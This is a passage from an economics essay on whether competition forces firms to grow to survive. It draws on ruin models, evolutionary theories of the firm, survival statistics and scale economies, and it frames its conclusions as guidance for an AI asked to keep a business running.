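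The result changes if the amount owners can withdraw each year is capped. Suppose the firm earns 100,000 dollars a year on average plus 4 percent of its assets, and its owners can withdraw at most 300,000 a year. Once its assets pass 5 million dollars, it earns more on average than the owners can take, and it has some chance of never failing. If the owners can withdraw 600,000 a year, this threshold rises to 12.5 million. As the cap rises further, the chance of lasting forever falls toward zero.

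Growth protects the firm in this example, but the example relies on Radner's assumption that swings in profit stay the same size as the firm grows. If the swings grew with its earnings, the larger firm would need more assets to absorb them. The model also treats all assets alike, although a firm with $5 million in machines and nothing in the bank may be unable to pay its staff. Dutta and Radner mention the division of earnings between cash and different projects as a subject for later work. A model without that choice cannot show whether an AI should save its next dollar or spend it on expansion.

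### How long is long enough?

A firm that is certain to fail eventually may still last for centuries. The example firm lasts only 21 years on average if it maximizes payouts, because its profits are unusually erratic. If their standard deviation were 100,000 dollars instead of 300,000, the best ceiling would be about 356,000 dollars, and the firm would last about 600 years on average. Few owners would give up any income today to make it last even longer.

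An AI with a mandate to keep the company alive forever would have to let cash reserves grow without limit, because any fixed ceiling on them makes ruin certain. One version of the AI's original inference therefore holds even on the solvency view. Survival does favor gathering resources, but the resource is cash, and the AI needs no new customers or factories to hold it.

The benefits of hoarding shrink quickly, though. With its original, erratic profits, the example firm lasts about 48 years on average if its reserves start at a ceiling of 1.2 million dollars. Raising both the ceiling and the starting reserves to 2 million dollars increases the average to about 360 years, and raising them to 3 million increases it to about 3,500. A mandate that names a period or an acceptable level of risk gives the AI a point at which it can stop saving.

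### Owners who want their money

Owners may also reasonably prefer dividends to survival, and a firm that pays them well for 50 years before failing may still have served them well. Once reserves pass the ceiling, saving another dollar makes the firm safer but the owners poorer, because they could have spent that dollar or invested it in another company.

People in a laboratory experiment leaned toward survival over profit. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) had participants withdraw earnings from a randomly fluctuating cash reserve that could run out. When the plan with the highest expected earnings also gave the firm a good chance of surviving, participants moved toward that plan. When it did not, they kept too much cash in reserve and continued to do so even though it cost them money.

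Oprea attributes this hoarding to a widespread bias toward survival, which persisted when he changed the feedback, the framing and the numbers. He shows in a supplement that the reserves participants chose made their earnings more variable than the best plan would have, so ordinary dislike of risk does not explain the hoarding. Human managers may therefore save more than their owners' interests justify, even without market pressure.

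Hoarding cash also invites a takeover if anyone can buy the company's shares. Suppose the example firm has 2 million dollars in cash and pays its shareholders a fixed 50,000 a year. At 5 percent interest, those payments are worth about 970,000 dollars, less than half the firm's cash. A buyer could take out 800,000 at once, run the firm with a cash ceiling of 1.2 million, and own something worth 2.8 million. Dutta and Radner think the costs of a takeover battle could leave managers some freedom to save too much, but the threat may still limit how much they save. An AI-run firm with a few private owners is safer from outside buyers, though its owners can order a payout.

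Investors might also rescue a firm that has run out of cash. Dutta and Radner allow for this and find that a profit maximizer could then survive, but only by repeatedly raising new money. If each rescue costs more than the last, the investors would eventually rather sell the firm's assets.

### Rivals and the survival bar

The ruin formula's most serious weakness as a guide to competition is that it ignores what rivals do. It assumes that average profit never changes, but profit falls when rivals raise the survival bar. Suppose the example firm has 600,000 dollars in reserve and rivals halve its average profit to 50,000. Its chance of ruin rises from 26 to 51 percent, and it would need 1.2 million dollars in reserve to bring the chance back to 26 percent. If rivals push its average profit to zero, the firm is certain to be ruined eventually, however large its reserve.

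Alchian's argument already allowed for this, because whether a firm makes a profit depends on its competitors. A firm that loses $50,000 a year on average and has $600,000 in the bank can expect to last 12 years. During that time, it can use some of the cash to improve its product or lower its costs.

Dutta and Radner report that in their preliminary work on rivals in the same product market, competition guaranteed neither that profit maximizers would outlast other firms nor that they would fail. They also describe a model, published in Dutta and Sundaram's *Survival and the art of profit maximization* (2003), in which firms that put survival first come to make up most of the population, while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. An AI told to keep its company in business could succeed by being among the survivors, but one told to keep its market share could not.

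## The case that market selection is too weak to dictate a plan

The growth and solvency views differ on what a firm needs to survive, but under both, competition removes the firms that lack it. Under the weak-selection view, competition may not do so reliably.

The ruin formula shows how weak selection can be. Suppose 200 firms each start with 200,000 dollars in cash and have profits as erratic as the example firm's. Half earn an average of 120,000 dollars a year and half earn 80,000. If none pays its owners anything, about 59 of the 100 better firms eventually fail, compared with 70 of the 100 worse ones. The better firms earn 50 percent more on average, yet even after unlimited time they make up only 58 percent of the survivors.

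### Penrose's objection

The economist Edith Penrose attacked the comparison between markets and natural selection in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). She disputed Alchian's claim that selection would work even if firms acted at random. According to Tokumaru's *Innovation and Organization*, she replied that competition cannot eliminate all but the best-adapted firms unless firms have motives. A firm without motives has no reason to undercut a rival or enter a profitable market, so it puts little pressure on its rivals.

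She also objected that firms change the conditions they face. Alchian's travelers depended on where the gas stations happened to be, but Penrose thought firms would try to get a station built on their own road. To predict which firms will survive, an economist would have to know how rivals, customers and suppliers react to each change, and how firms respond in turn. Penrose thought economists knew very little about this. An AI manager has the same difficulty if it tries to work out from general principles what its market will reward in ten years.

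Penrose also objected to biological language on political grounds. She thought it made the growth of large firms seem natural and even inevitable, and so drew attention away from human decisions and public policy. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, reports that she cited John D. Rockefeller, who had compared a large business to a prize rose grown by sacrificing the buds around it. Levallois argues that her dislike of social Darwinism, the use of evolution to defend unrestrained competition, influenced her view of Alchian. Even if it did, her point about motives still needs an answer. She became friendlier to evolutionary economics later in life.

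In 1955 Penrose wrote that "a predisposition to grow is inherent in the very nature of firms", but she traced it to human motives, usually the search for profits. Marx thought competition would impose growth on owners whatever they wanted. If Penrose was right, an AI manager would have a drive to expand only if its mandate or training gave it one.

### What selection needs in order to work

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, accepted part of Penrose's criticism and tried to repair the theory. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes Winter's work as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which selection could favor maximizers. Several conditions must hold, and any of them may fail to hold in real markets.

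Market selection can work only if firms follow lasting rules. Winter distinguished these rules from the actions they produce. A firm that always sets its price 20 percent above its average cost will change its price when its costs change, but it keeps the same rule. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and the one with the better rule grows by 10 percent a year while the other stays the same size. After ten years, the firm that grew has 72 percent of their joint capacity. If the two then swap rules, they are equal again ten years later.

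Market selection also requires profitable firms to expand. In Winter's model, profitable firms reinvest and grow, and firms with losses shrink. But a firm can put its profits in the bank instead, as the solvency view allows. If every profitable firm in a market did this, the less profitable firms would lose no customers to them. The pressure on an AI-run firm to expand therefore depends partly on what its rivals do with their money.

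A third condition is that market conditions stay the same long enough for firms with good rules to pull ahead, but the growth of successful firms can change those conditions, for example by pushing up the price of their inputs. A fourth is that new firms with poor rules don't keep arriving in large numbers, because they can then dominate an industry even though each of them is less likely to survive.

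Even where all of this works, firms with poor rules may remain. Winter's model can settle at a point where every surviving firm makes zero profit, so none grows or shrinks. Suppose that a firm making *q* units a week has costs, including a normal return to its owners, of

400 + 0.04*q*² dollars

Suppose a firm's cost per unit is lowest at 100 units, where it is 8 dollars. If the price is also 8 dollars, a firm that calculates its best output makes 100 units and breaks even. A firm that makes 100 units out of habit also breaks even. Selection depends on what firms do, whatever their reasons, so it cannot favor one over the other.

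A rise in wages would expose the difference. If the 0.04 in the formula goes up to 0.0625, the output with the lowest cost per unit falls to 80 units, at 10 dollars each. Once the price has settled at 10 dollars, the calculating firm makes 80 units and breaks even. The other firm still makes 100 and loses 25 dollars a week. With 1,000 dollars in reserve, it can carry on for 40 weeks, and if wages fall again before then, it survives. As Tokumaru explains, selection removes such firms only if the change is both large and lasting, and it is uncertain how often that happens.

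Later simulations made the outcome look even less predictable. Tokumaru describes a 1986 model by Ulrich Witt in which profit-maximizing firms were the most profitable but survived less well than firms that followed adaptive rules. The maximizers had built almost exactly the capacity they expected to need, which left them little margin when demand changed. In a 2002 simulation by Lee and Deguchi, some firms maximized profit, others market share and others technological progress. None of the three types took over the industry. Simulation results depend on the assumptions used, but this one at least shows that firms pursuing market share need not come to dominate their industry.

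### Measuring selection

The economist Tjalling Koopmans, whom Blume and Easley quote, thought that anyone who believes in profit maximization because of selection should start by assuming selection itself. That requires a way to measure selection, and a formula that George Price published in 1970 to describe biological evolution also works for firms.

Let *z* be a firm's productivity, meaning its output for a given amount of input, and let *g* be its size next year divided by its size this year. A firm that closes has a *g* of zero. Bars mark averages across the market, in which larger firms count for more. Then

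Δ*z̄* = Cov(*g*, *z*)/*ḡ* + E(*g*Δ*z*)/*ḡ*

The left side is the change in the market's average productivity. Cov(*g*, *z*), the covariance of growth and productivity, measures selection among firms and is positive when more productive firms grow faster. E(*g*Δ*z*) measures change within firms as their average improvement, with extra weight on those that grow.

The formula follows from how market shares change. Each firm's share next year is its present share times *g*/*ḡ*, so next year's average productivity is the average of *g*(*z* + Δ*z*), divided by *ḡ*. The average of *gz* equals *ḡz̄* plus the covariance of *g* and *z*. Subtracting this year's average, *z̄*, leaves the two terms.

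Suppose a market has two firms of equal size, with productivity of 1.0 and 1.2. The more productive firm grows by 10 percent and the other doesn't grow, so their growth factors are 1.1 and 1.0, which average 1.05. The more productive firm is 0.05 above average in growth and 0.1 above average in productivity, and the other is below average by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Dividing by 1.05 gives 0.0048, so the market's average productivity rises only from 1.100 to about 1.105. If both firms had instead stayed the same size and become 1 percent more productive, the average would have risen to 1.111.

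The effect compounds, as reinvested profits do. At this pace, the more productive firm has 95 percent of the market after 31 years. If it grows by only 1 percent a year, reaching that share takes almost 300 years. In either case, an AI with a five-year mandate could run the less productive firm and see little of the effect, provided the firm still covered its costs.

Entry by less productive firms can cancel the gain. If new firms with an average productivity of 1.05 take a tenth of the market during the first year, the market average ends the year at 1.099, slightly below where it began, even though the better firm has outgrown its old rival.

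Another measure of selection is the share of the variation in firms' growth that productivity explains. The two measures can give very different impressions. Suppose a large market has equal numbers of the two kinds of firm, and the better ones still grow 10 percentage points faster on average, but luck also moves each firm's growth up or down with a standard deviation of 25 points. Productivity then explains only about 4 percent of the variation in growth, yet the market's average productivity still rises to 1.105, because the luck averages out across many firms.

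Luck does not average out for a single firm. If it follows a normal distribution and is independent from year to year, a given better firm outgrows a given worse one in only about 61 percent of years. A low figure for explained growth is therefore good evidence that one firm's growth is a weak guide to its quality, but poor evidence that selection has no effect on the market. An AI that fell behind a rival for a year or two would have little reason to conclude that its plan was wrong.

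### Productive firms and profitable firms

Productivity is also hard to measure. Many studies have data on a plant's revenue but not on how many units it sold. Suppose one plant makes 120 units per worker and sells them for 8 dollars each, while another makes 100 units per worker and sells them for 11. The first plant is more efficient, but it looks less productive when measured by revenue, because it takes in 960 dollars per worker and the second takes in 1,100.

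Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe quantities and prices separately. Producers with higher physical productivity (more output for the same input) tended to charge lower prices, while those with higher revenue productivity tended to charge higher ones. Earlier research that linked revenue productivity to survival had therefore mixed the effect of efficiency with that of demand and understated both.

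This weakens one argument for the weak-selection view. If a study finds that productive firms are barely more likely to survive, it may have measured productivity badly. But the finding also means that efficiency is not the only thing that keeps a producer in business. The second plant in the example can survive despite its higher costs as long as customers will pay 11 dollars. An AI could protect that plant by keeping those customers satisfied, or protect the first plant by keeping its costs low, without having to make either plant bigger.

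The same study is relevant to Winter's worry about entrants. Foster and colleagues found that young producers charge less than established ones, so revenue figures understate how productive the newcomers are. In the industries they studied, entry contributed more to productivity growth than earlier work had suggested. Entry can therefore raise the productivity a firm needs to survive, as well as add untested firms to the market.

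Market selection is also weak because customers and lenders judge a firm as a whole. Tokumaru quotes a later argument by Winter that a very good solution to one problem can make up for blunders elsewhere in the firm. A restaurant chain with an excellent menu may survive overspending on new branches, and rivals who copy the chain may copy the overspending too. A successful firm's growth is therefore weak evidence that growth caused its success, and an AI that learned its strategy from successful companies could easily imitate their mistakes.

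### Slow adjustment and persistent luck

Markets can also take so long to adjust that their present state reveals little about what they will eventually favor. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, reviews several models of such slow adjustment. In 1994 Carroll and Harrison simulated competition among organizations, using values based on a large body of earlier evidence. The simulated populations took a very long time to settle, and in many cases a stronger strategy never displaced a weaker one that had gained enough of a foothold early on.

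That result gives some support to early expansion, because a firm that grows first may keep its position even if a better competitor arrives later. But the advantage comes from timing, so it does not follow that an established firm has to keep growing.

Luck distorts selection more when it lasts. The same review describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which performance depends on skill and on luck that carries over from one period to the next. When extreme luck is common enough, very good results reflect luck more than skill, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

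Extreme luck can make success a poor guide to skill. Suppose skilled firms earn 10 on average and unskilled firms earn 5, and an investor looks only at firms that earned more than 40. A skilled firm needs luck worth more than 30 to qualify, and an unskilled one needs more than 35. If luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, skilled firms are almost six times as likely to exceed 40. If large strokes of luck are more common, so that the chance of luck greater than *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*², skilled firms are only 1.36 times as likely. An investor who backs the highest earners would then barely be selecting for skill.

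Selection may also act before a firm has learned enough to do well. The review cites work by Levinthal and Posen on this short-sightedness. A firm that improves slowly but thoroughly can fail before the improvement arrives, while a firm that learns less but sooner stays in business. An AI that spends two years experimenting with prices and products needs enough cash to last that long, however good the experiments are.

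Market selection may be weaker for large organizations. William Barnett argued in 1997 that they have institutional advantages that protect them from failure even when they are weak competitors, while small organizations survive only if they are strong. He predicted that large survivors would therefore put less competitive pressure on their rivals, and his data supported the prediction. Size might help a firm survive without making it more competitive, so the mandate's two goals, survival and competitiveness, could require different plans.

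### A monopolist without entrants

Selection is weakest where a firm has no rivals. In the earlier example, where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to make, a monopolist maximizes its profit at 2,025 by making 45 units. If it misjudges demand and makes 60, it earns 1,800. The mistake costs it 11 percent of its profit, but it can repeat it every year and stay in business.

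Leoni (2008), in *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit*, reached a similar conclusion in a model with an uncertain future. A monopolist has to arrange its inputs one period ahead, based on its forecasts, and pay for them out of retained earnings. Worse forecasts lower its long-run profits, but profits stay above zero unless the forecasts are extremely erratic.

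Leoni then added entrants that compete with the monopolist by choosing how much to produce. If at least one entrant forecasts accurately and the monopolist does not, the monopolist's profit falls toward zero with probability one, and the most accurate firm takes over its market power. The firms in the model differ only in their forecasts, so the entrant doesn't need lower costs. It wins the market because it puts its money into the situations most likely to arise.

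All entrants in the model arrive at the start and none can leave, so the result does not show how long a careless monopolist would last in a market that new firms could enter at any time. Leoni also points out that a firm has no reason to enter if entry costs as much as the monopolist's lifetime profits. A badly run monopolist is therefore safer when its market is more expensive to enter. The model tests the accuracy of forecasts and gives no separate advantage to a firm that has decided to grow.

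### Weak on average, severe in places

An average across many markets can hide a few in which selection is very strong. Suppose an economy has ten markets of equal size, each with two equally large firms whose productivity is 1.0 and 1.2. Over a year, neither firm changes size in nine of the markets. In the tenth, the better firm doubles in size and the other closes. Average productivity rises from 1.1 to 1.2 in the tenth market, but only to 1.11 in the whole economy. A study of the whole economy would report weak selection, even though selection in one market was strong enough to close a firm. The pressure on an AI-run firm depends on the strength of selection in its own market.

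Selection can also be weak for years and then suddenly become severe. In the example of the 200 firms with erratic profits, a slump might permanently cut every firm's average profit by 100,000 dollars just after they open. The better firms would then earn 20,000 a year on average, and the worse ones would lose 20,000. All 100 of the worse firms would eventually fail, leaving only better firms. In normal conditions, the same difference in profit raised the better firms' share of the survivors to only 58 percent.

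However, about 91 of the 100 better firms also fail, because their profits have become too small to rebuild their cash after a loss. This happens even though the slump separates the better firms from the worse ones perfectly. If each of the better firms had entered the slump with 2 million dollars in reserve, about 59 would have survived. They would have had to save that money in earlier years, when competition put little pressure on them to do so.

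## Whether growing firms survive longer

If competition forces firms to grow, those that grow should close less often than those that don't. Researchers have checked this against payroll records, bank accounts and job advertisements. Firms with rising sales tend to last longer, but part of the difference could arise even if growth did not protect firms. Firms that spend early to grow fail more often.

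### How long firms last

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 20.4 percent of the private workplaces that opened in the US in March 2013 closed in their first year, and 34.7 percent were still open after ten. A table by the Commerce Institute puts survival after five years at 50.6 percent. Together, these figures imply that about 11 percent of the remaining workplaces closed in each of years two through five, and about 7 percent in each of years six through ten.

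Newer workplaces have done about as well. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) reports that 51.6 percent of workplaces that opened in March 2019 were still operating five years later. LendingTree gives a first-year failure rate of 22.1 percent for the year to March 2025. Survival varies more by industry than by year, with ten-year rates ranging from 24.5 percent in mining to 50.5 percent in agriculture.

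Closures become rarer with age, but this could happen even if no firm became safer as it got older. Suppose half of all new firms have a 30 percent chance of closing each year, the other half have a 5 percent chance, and these chances never change. In the first year, 17.5 percent of the firms close. The rate falls to 9.5 percent of the remaining firms in the sixth year and 6.1 percent in the eleventh, because most of the risky firms have already closed.

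Among companies listed on a stock exchange, age seems to make little difference to survival. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009 and found that a company's chance of disappearing in a given year was roughly the same however old it was. One possible reason is that companies have usually survived their riskiest years before they list.

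In this study, a company counts as dead when it stops reporting sales, and mergers and acquisitions caused far more of these deaths than liquidation did. A company that grew until a rival bought it at a high price is therefore counted the same way as one that collapsed. If growing companies attract more buyers, growth could appear to shorten their lives.

Small firms also close for a mix of reasons. Saridakis, Frankish and Storey (2022), in *Unpacking New Firm Exit*, followed businesses that opened an account with Barclays Bank in England and Wales in the spring of 2004. Within ten years, 82 percent had closed, a higher share than in the US figures, which leave out businesses with no employees. Only 16 percent of the businesses closed after defaulting on the bank. The other 66 percent closed without leaving it unpaid debts, and many of their owners may have found something better to do.

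### Why larger firms close less often

Larger firms also have lower exit rates. Saridakis and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Hart and Oulton, which found that among firms with up to 500 workers, each doubling of the workforce reduced the exit rate by 5 percent. If the reduction is proportional, growing from 10 workers to 80 would lower a firm's chance of closing only from 10 percent to 8.6 percent.

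Even this gain may come from something other than size, such as the founder's savings or the quality of the business. A founder with plenty of savings can open a larger firm and pay its bills through a bad winter. If the savings protect the firm, a poorer founder who borrows to reach the same size will not be equally safe. Similarly, a good cook brings in the customers that let a café take on waiters and stay open, so taking on waiters will not save a café with a bad cook.

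In some comparisons, growth appears to matter far more to survival. In 1989, Phillips and Kirchhoff reported on new American firms that started with one to four employees. Those that never added a worker had a 26 percent chance of lasting six years, while those that added at least one had a 65 percent chance. Adding more workers after the first made little difference.

A gap of this size can appear even if hiring has no effect on survival. Suppose that 1,000 firms open and 400 close within two years, before any of them has hired. Half of the remaining 600, chosen at random, then hire a worker, and a third of the firms in each half close by the end of the sixth year. Of the 300 firms that hired, 200 survive, or 67 percent. Of the 700 that never hired, 200 survive, or 29 percent. The firms that hired look safer only because they had to last two years before they could hire. This may not be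 what happened in Phillips and Kirchhoff's data, but their percentages alone cannot rule it out.

### Growth in the bank records

One way to avoid this problem is to compare only firms that have reached the same age. Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2011), in *Growth Paths and Survival Chances*, did this with just over 5,000 of the Barclays businesses, measuring sales by payments into their accounts. They took the 2,184 firms that had lasted five years, sorted them by their sales growth in each year since the first, and counted how many closed in the sixth year.

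They called a year one of growth if the firm's sales grew faster than those of the median firm, and one of decline if they grew more slowly. Four years of growth or decline make 16 possible paths. These are some of the exit rates:

| Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Closed in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| growth | growth | growth | growth | 5.7% |
| decline | decline | growth | growth | 9.1% |
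| growth | growth | growth | decline | 20.6% |
| decline | decline | decline | decline | 23.0% |
| growth | growth | decline | decline | 25.8% |
| growth | decline | decline | decline | 32.9% |

(The text of the working paper gives slightly different figures, such as 26.4 percent for firms that declined every year.)

Firms that grew every year were about a quarter as likely to close as firms that declined every year. But recent growth seems to matter much more than early growth. Firms that grew for the first two years and then declined closed almost three times as often as firms that declined first and then grew. Firms that grew in the first year and declined in the next three closed most often. Early growth may have left some of them with staff and premises that their later sales could not pay for, though the records do not show whether this happened.

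In these comparisons, "growth" only means doing better than the median firm. The median firm's sales fell by about 6 percent in the fifth year, so a firm that shrank by 5 percent that year counts as growing. Firms also often survived falling sales. More than half of those still trading in the sixth year, during a recession, had lower sales than the year before.

Falling sales may also be a sign of a coming closure rather than its cause. A firm that is about to close often loses customers first, and an owner who has decided to close may turn down new work.

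### Chance, cash and disappointment

Coad and colleagues explain the results with a theory they call gambler's ruin. As in the ruin formula, a firm closes when random losses use up its resources, which they compare to a gambler's chips. In this account, growth helps only because it adds to those resources, so a founder who starts with more of them gets the same protection without growing.

Part of the theory fits the records well. Exit rates started low, rose as firms used up their initial money, and then fell. Firms that started larger than the median had lower exit rates, and their rates peaked after about two years, much later than those of smaller firms. The 16 growth paths were also almost equally common, each accounting for between 5 and 8 percent of firms. Slightly fewer than half of the firms that had grown three years in a row grew again in the fourth. An AI manager that built new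 capacity because sales had been rising would therefore have had little reason to expect the rise to continue.

Another result fits less well. If only the stock of chips matters, two firms of equal size should be equally safe, whatever their history. Coad and colleagues instead found that, among firms of the same current size, those that had grown more were more likely to survive. Take a firm with an 85 percent chance of surviving the sixth year. Their estimates imply that if its sales had doubled since it opened, the chance would be about 88 percent, but if it had been twice as large from the beginning, only about 86 percent. (This assumes that they measured start-up sales on a logarithmic scale, as they did current sales.)

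One possible explanation for the link between growth and survival is that owners judge a firm by its progress. An owner who has built up a small business expects it to do well, while an owner whose larger business has shrunk to the same size may be disappointed and close it. If so, the link comes partly from owners' feelings, and an AI with a mandate to keep the firm alive would not have that reason to give up. Sales are also a poor measure of cash reserves. A firm can sell a great deal and have nothing in the bank, so past growth may predict survival because growing firms had saved more.

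Other signs in the accounts suggest that cash matters to survival. Firms were more likely to close if their sales swung widely from month to month or if they exceeded their overdraft limits. Adding such information to the standard facts about founder, industry, region and sales raised the pseudo-*R*², a measure of how well a model fits, from 0.10 to 0.14. Adding four years of sales growth raised it only to 0.16. In the version they published in 2013, with 6,247 start-ups, Coad and colleagues again found that growth paths were close to random but affected survival.

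Saridakis and colleagues found a similar pattern over ten years. Firms that used an overdraft were less likely to close, but firms that spent long periods over their limit were more likely to. Firms with loans or overdrafts were also more likely to default, partly because a firm that owes the bank nothing cannot default. Borrowing can cover a firm's bills until money comes in, but the records do not show that borrowing to expand makes a firm safer.

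### Spending before the customers come

A firm can spend money on expansion without increasing its sales. An AI running a firm can choose whether to expand but not how many customers it gets, so evidence about expansion is more useful to it than evidence about sales growth.

Lee and Kim (2024), in *When do startups scale*, studied the timing of start-ups' decision to scale, which they define as committing resources to carry out the main business idea and win more customers. Start-ups don't announce when they begin scaling, so Lee and Kim used the date a company first advertised for managers and sales staff, whom start-ups usually hire at that point.

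A start-up that scales early may establish itself before anyone can copy it, but it may also commit its money to an idea that customers don't want and stop experimenting before it finds out. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, research by two people at the school found that companies that scaled within six to twelve months of their founding were 20 to 40 percent more likely to fail. If 10 percent of other start-ups failed in a year, about 12 to 14 percent of the early scalers would. Early scalers were also no more likely to be acquired or go public. The link with failure was particularly strong for platform companies, which connect groups of users such as drivers and passengers, although people often cite platforms as the businesses that most need to grow fast.

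The timing problem in the hiring example works in the opposite direction here. A start-up that fails in its third month never gets to scale. If the comparison includes such companies, they make waiting look more dangerous than it is, so correcting for them would strengthen Lee and Kim's result.

However, founders do not choose at random when to scale. Overconfident founders may hire early and also make other mistakes, which would make early hiring look more harmful than it is. Founders with an unusually good product may also hire early, which would hide some of the harm. Lee once ran a start-up that scaled on its investors' advice and failed. He told Knowledge at Wharton that it had spent its cash without thinking carefully about strategy. Testing whether early scaling causes failure would require comparing similar companies whose hiring dates differed for an outside reason, such as a delay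 in receiving money that investors had already promised.

### Profit first or growth first

A firm that waits to grow until its product sells still has to decide whether to grow before or after it earns good profits. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2014), some earlier studies found that growth and profitability rose together, some found that one fell as the other rose, and some found no relationship.

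Davidsson, Steffens and Fitzsimmons (2009), in *Growing profitable or growing from profits*, sorted firms by profit and growth, then checked them again a few years later. Their data covered several thousand firms in Australia and Sweden, according to QUT, Davidsson's university. Firms that started with high profits and low growth were more likely to end up with high profits and high growth than firms that started with high growth and low profits.

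The original data came from the 1990s and followed firms for three years at most. Ben-Hafaïedh and Hamelin (2022), in *Questioning the Growth Dogma*, repeated the study on close to 40 percent of all small and medium-sized firms in the European Union, a sample of about 650,000 firms in 28 countries according to Davidsson's *Why companies should focus on profits before growth*. They confirmed the result over a longer period and with other statistical methods.

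With so many firms, the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke, but it may not come from the order in which firms pursued the two goals. Suppose growth is a coin toss each year, much as in the Barclays records, while profitability tends to last. A highly profitable firm has a 70 percent chance of staying highly profitable, and a less profitable firm has a 20 percent chance of becoming so. A firm that starts with only high profits then has a 35 percent chance of having both high profits and high growth later, compared with 10 percent for a firm that starts with only high growth. The first firm does better only because it is already highly profitable, and high profits are harder to gain than high growth.

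This explanation is no more encouraging for a firm that wants to grow before it is profitable. The usual argument for doing so is that size will bring profits later, through lower costs or a stronger market position. If that were generally true, fast-growing firms with low profits should have caught up on profits more often than they did. This is evidence against growth as a general route to profitability, though it may still work in particular industries.

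Both studies measure later performance rather than survival, so they bear only indirectly on an AI's mandate. A profitable firm can pay for its own expansion and has something left if the expansion disappoints. A firm that grows at a loss needs lenders or investors to keep funding it.

### Growth that follows demand

The evidence favors paying for expansion out of profit once customers are already buying. The example firm might wait for a year in which it turns away orders, then spend that year's profit on capacity to fill them. It would still have its original 200,000 dollars in the bank to cover a bad year, which it would not if it had already spent most of that money on a sales team.

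This advice rests mostly on evidence from young and small firms. Median sales in the Barclays sample never reached 55,000 pounds a year, and a corner shop's records are weak evidence about a carmaker's need to keep up with its rivals. The studies also average over many industries, so being small could greatly raise a firm's risk of failure in a few of them without much effect on the overall figures.

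Chance did not decide which firms grew in any of these studies. Close bids for public contracts offer something closer to a random test. When two similar firms bid for a contract and one wins by a fraction of a percent, the winner gains sales that the loser nearly got. If narrow winners closed less often than narrow losers over the following years, the extra sales would be the likely reason. But this comparison would cover only firms that expand after signing a customer, so it would not show whether a firm should expand in the hope of finding one.

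## When scale economies make size a condition of survival

The Barclays businesses were mostly very small, and such businesses often last for years beside much larger rivals. But in some industries, larger firms make a product so much more cheaply that a small firm cannot cover its costs, however well its managers run it. In those industries, the third step of "grow or die" holds, because a firm has to reach a certain size to keep up.

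### Where scale economies come from

Fixed costs are the simplest source of scale economies. Suppose the example firm sells 100,000 units a year at 10 dollars each. Its variable costs are 6 dollars a unit, and its fixed costs of 300,000 dollars add another 3 dollars a unit. If its premises and staff could handle up to 300,000 units, its cost per unit would fall as it sold more.

| Units a year | Fixed cost per unit | Total cost per unit |
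|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $6.00 | $12.00 |
| 100,000 | $3.00 | $9.00 |
| 150,000 | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| 200,000 | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| 300,000 | $1.00 | $7.00 |

To make more than 300,000 units, the firm would need a second building and more staff, and its cost per unit would not fall below 7 dollars. Its minimum efficient scale is therefore 300,000 units. According to ITIF's *Why the U.S. Economy Needs More Consolidation, Not Less* (2024), a think-tank article in favor of larger firms, growth stops benefiting a firm once problems such as coordination outweigh the further savings.

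Learning by doing depends on how much a firm has made since it started, not on how much it makes in a year. *Getting Big Too Fast* (Sterman, Henderson and colleagues, 2007) describes a 70 percent learning curve as typical, which means that cost per unit falls by 30 percent each time a firm's total past output doubles. A product that costs $10 to make after the first 10,000 units costs $7 after 20,000 and $4.90 after 40,000. A late entrant that matches the leader's yearly output still has higher costs, unless it can learn from the leader's experience. Agarwal and Gort (1996) suggest that this becomes easier as an industry matures, because trade journals spread knowledge and firms can hire experienced technicians.

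Large buyers often pay less for supplies. A 10 percent discount on variable costs would save the example firm 60,000 dollars a year and raise its profit from 100,000 to 160,000. Part of the discount may reflect a real saving, as when one full truck replaces ten small deliveries, and part may reflect only the supplier's fear of losing a big customer. Small firms can sometimes get the same discount by ordering together.

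Network effects raise what customers will pay rather than lowering costs. Suppose a messaging service costs 4 dollars a month per user to run, and each user values it at 2 dollars a month plus 1 dollar for every 10,000 people on it. With fewer than 20,000 users, nobody will pay enough to cover the cost. With 50,000, each will pay up to 7 dollars. But the network that matters may be small. A service that matches plumbers with households needs enough of both in one town, and users in other towns add nothing.

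### How many firms a market can hold

Dividing the size of a market by the minimum efficient scale gives the number of firms that it can hold at the lowest cost:

*N* = *Q* / *q*

Here *Q* is the quantity customers buy when the price equals the lowest cost per unit, and *q* is the minimum efficient scale. The example firm's market has room for ten firms of efficient size if customers would buy 3 million units a year at 7 dollars, but only two if they would buy 600,000.

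If rivals reached that size and competed the price down to $7, the example firm would lose $2 on each of its 100,000 units, and its $200,000 in cash would last one year. If the large firms kept the price at $9.50, it would still earn $50,000 a year. A small firm's survival can therefore depend on how hard its large rivals compete with each other.

Whether a firm must grow to survive also depends on how steeply costs fall with size. If the large firms' unit cost were $8.80 instead of $7, and they charged that price, the example firm would lose only $20,000 a year. It would have ten years to cut its costs by 20 cents a unit, which it might manage without growing.

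Large firms dominate some industries where they have little cost advantage. *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration* (Pollock, 2005) describes a 1990 review in which Scherer and Ross found that efficiency in an industry tended to be similar over a wide range of firm sizes. They tentatively concluded that American manufacturing was considerably more concentrated than scale economies required. An AI running a firm should therefore not assume that it has to match the size of its largest competitors to survive.

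### Judging size by who survives

Outsiders seldom know each firm's unit costs. Stigler (1958), in *The Economies of Scale*, proposed the survivor technique to get around this. An economist sorts the firms in an industry into size classes and compares each class's share of output at two dates. A class is of efficient size if its share rises and of inefficient size if its share falls. If firms that make fewer than 100,000 units a year go from 40 percent of output to 25 percent in ten years, Stigler would infer that they are too small.

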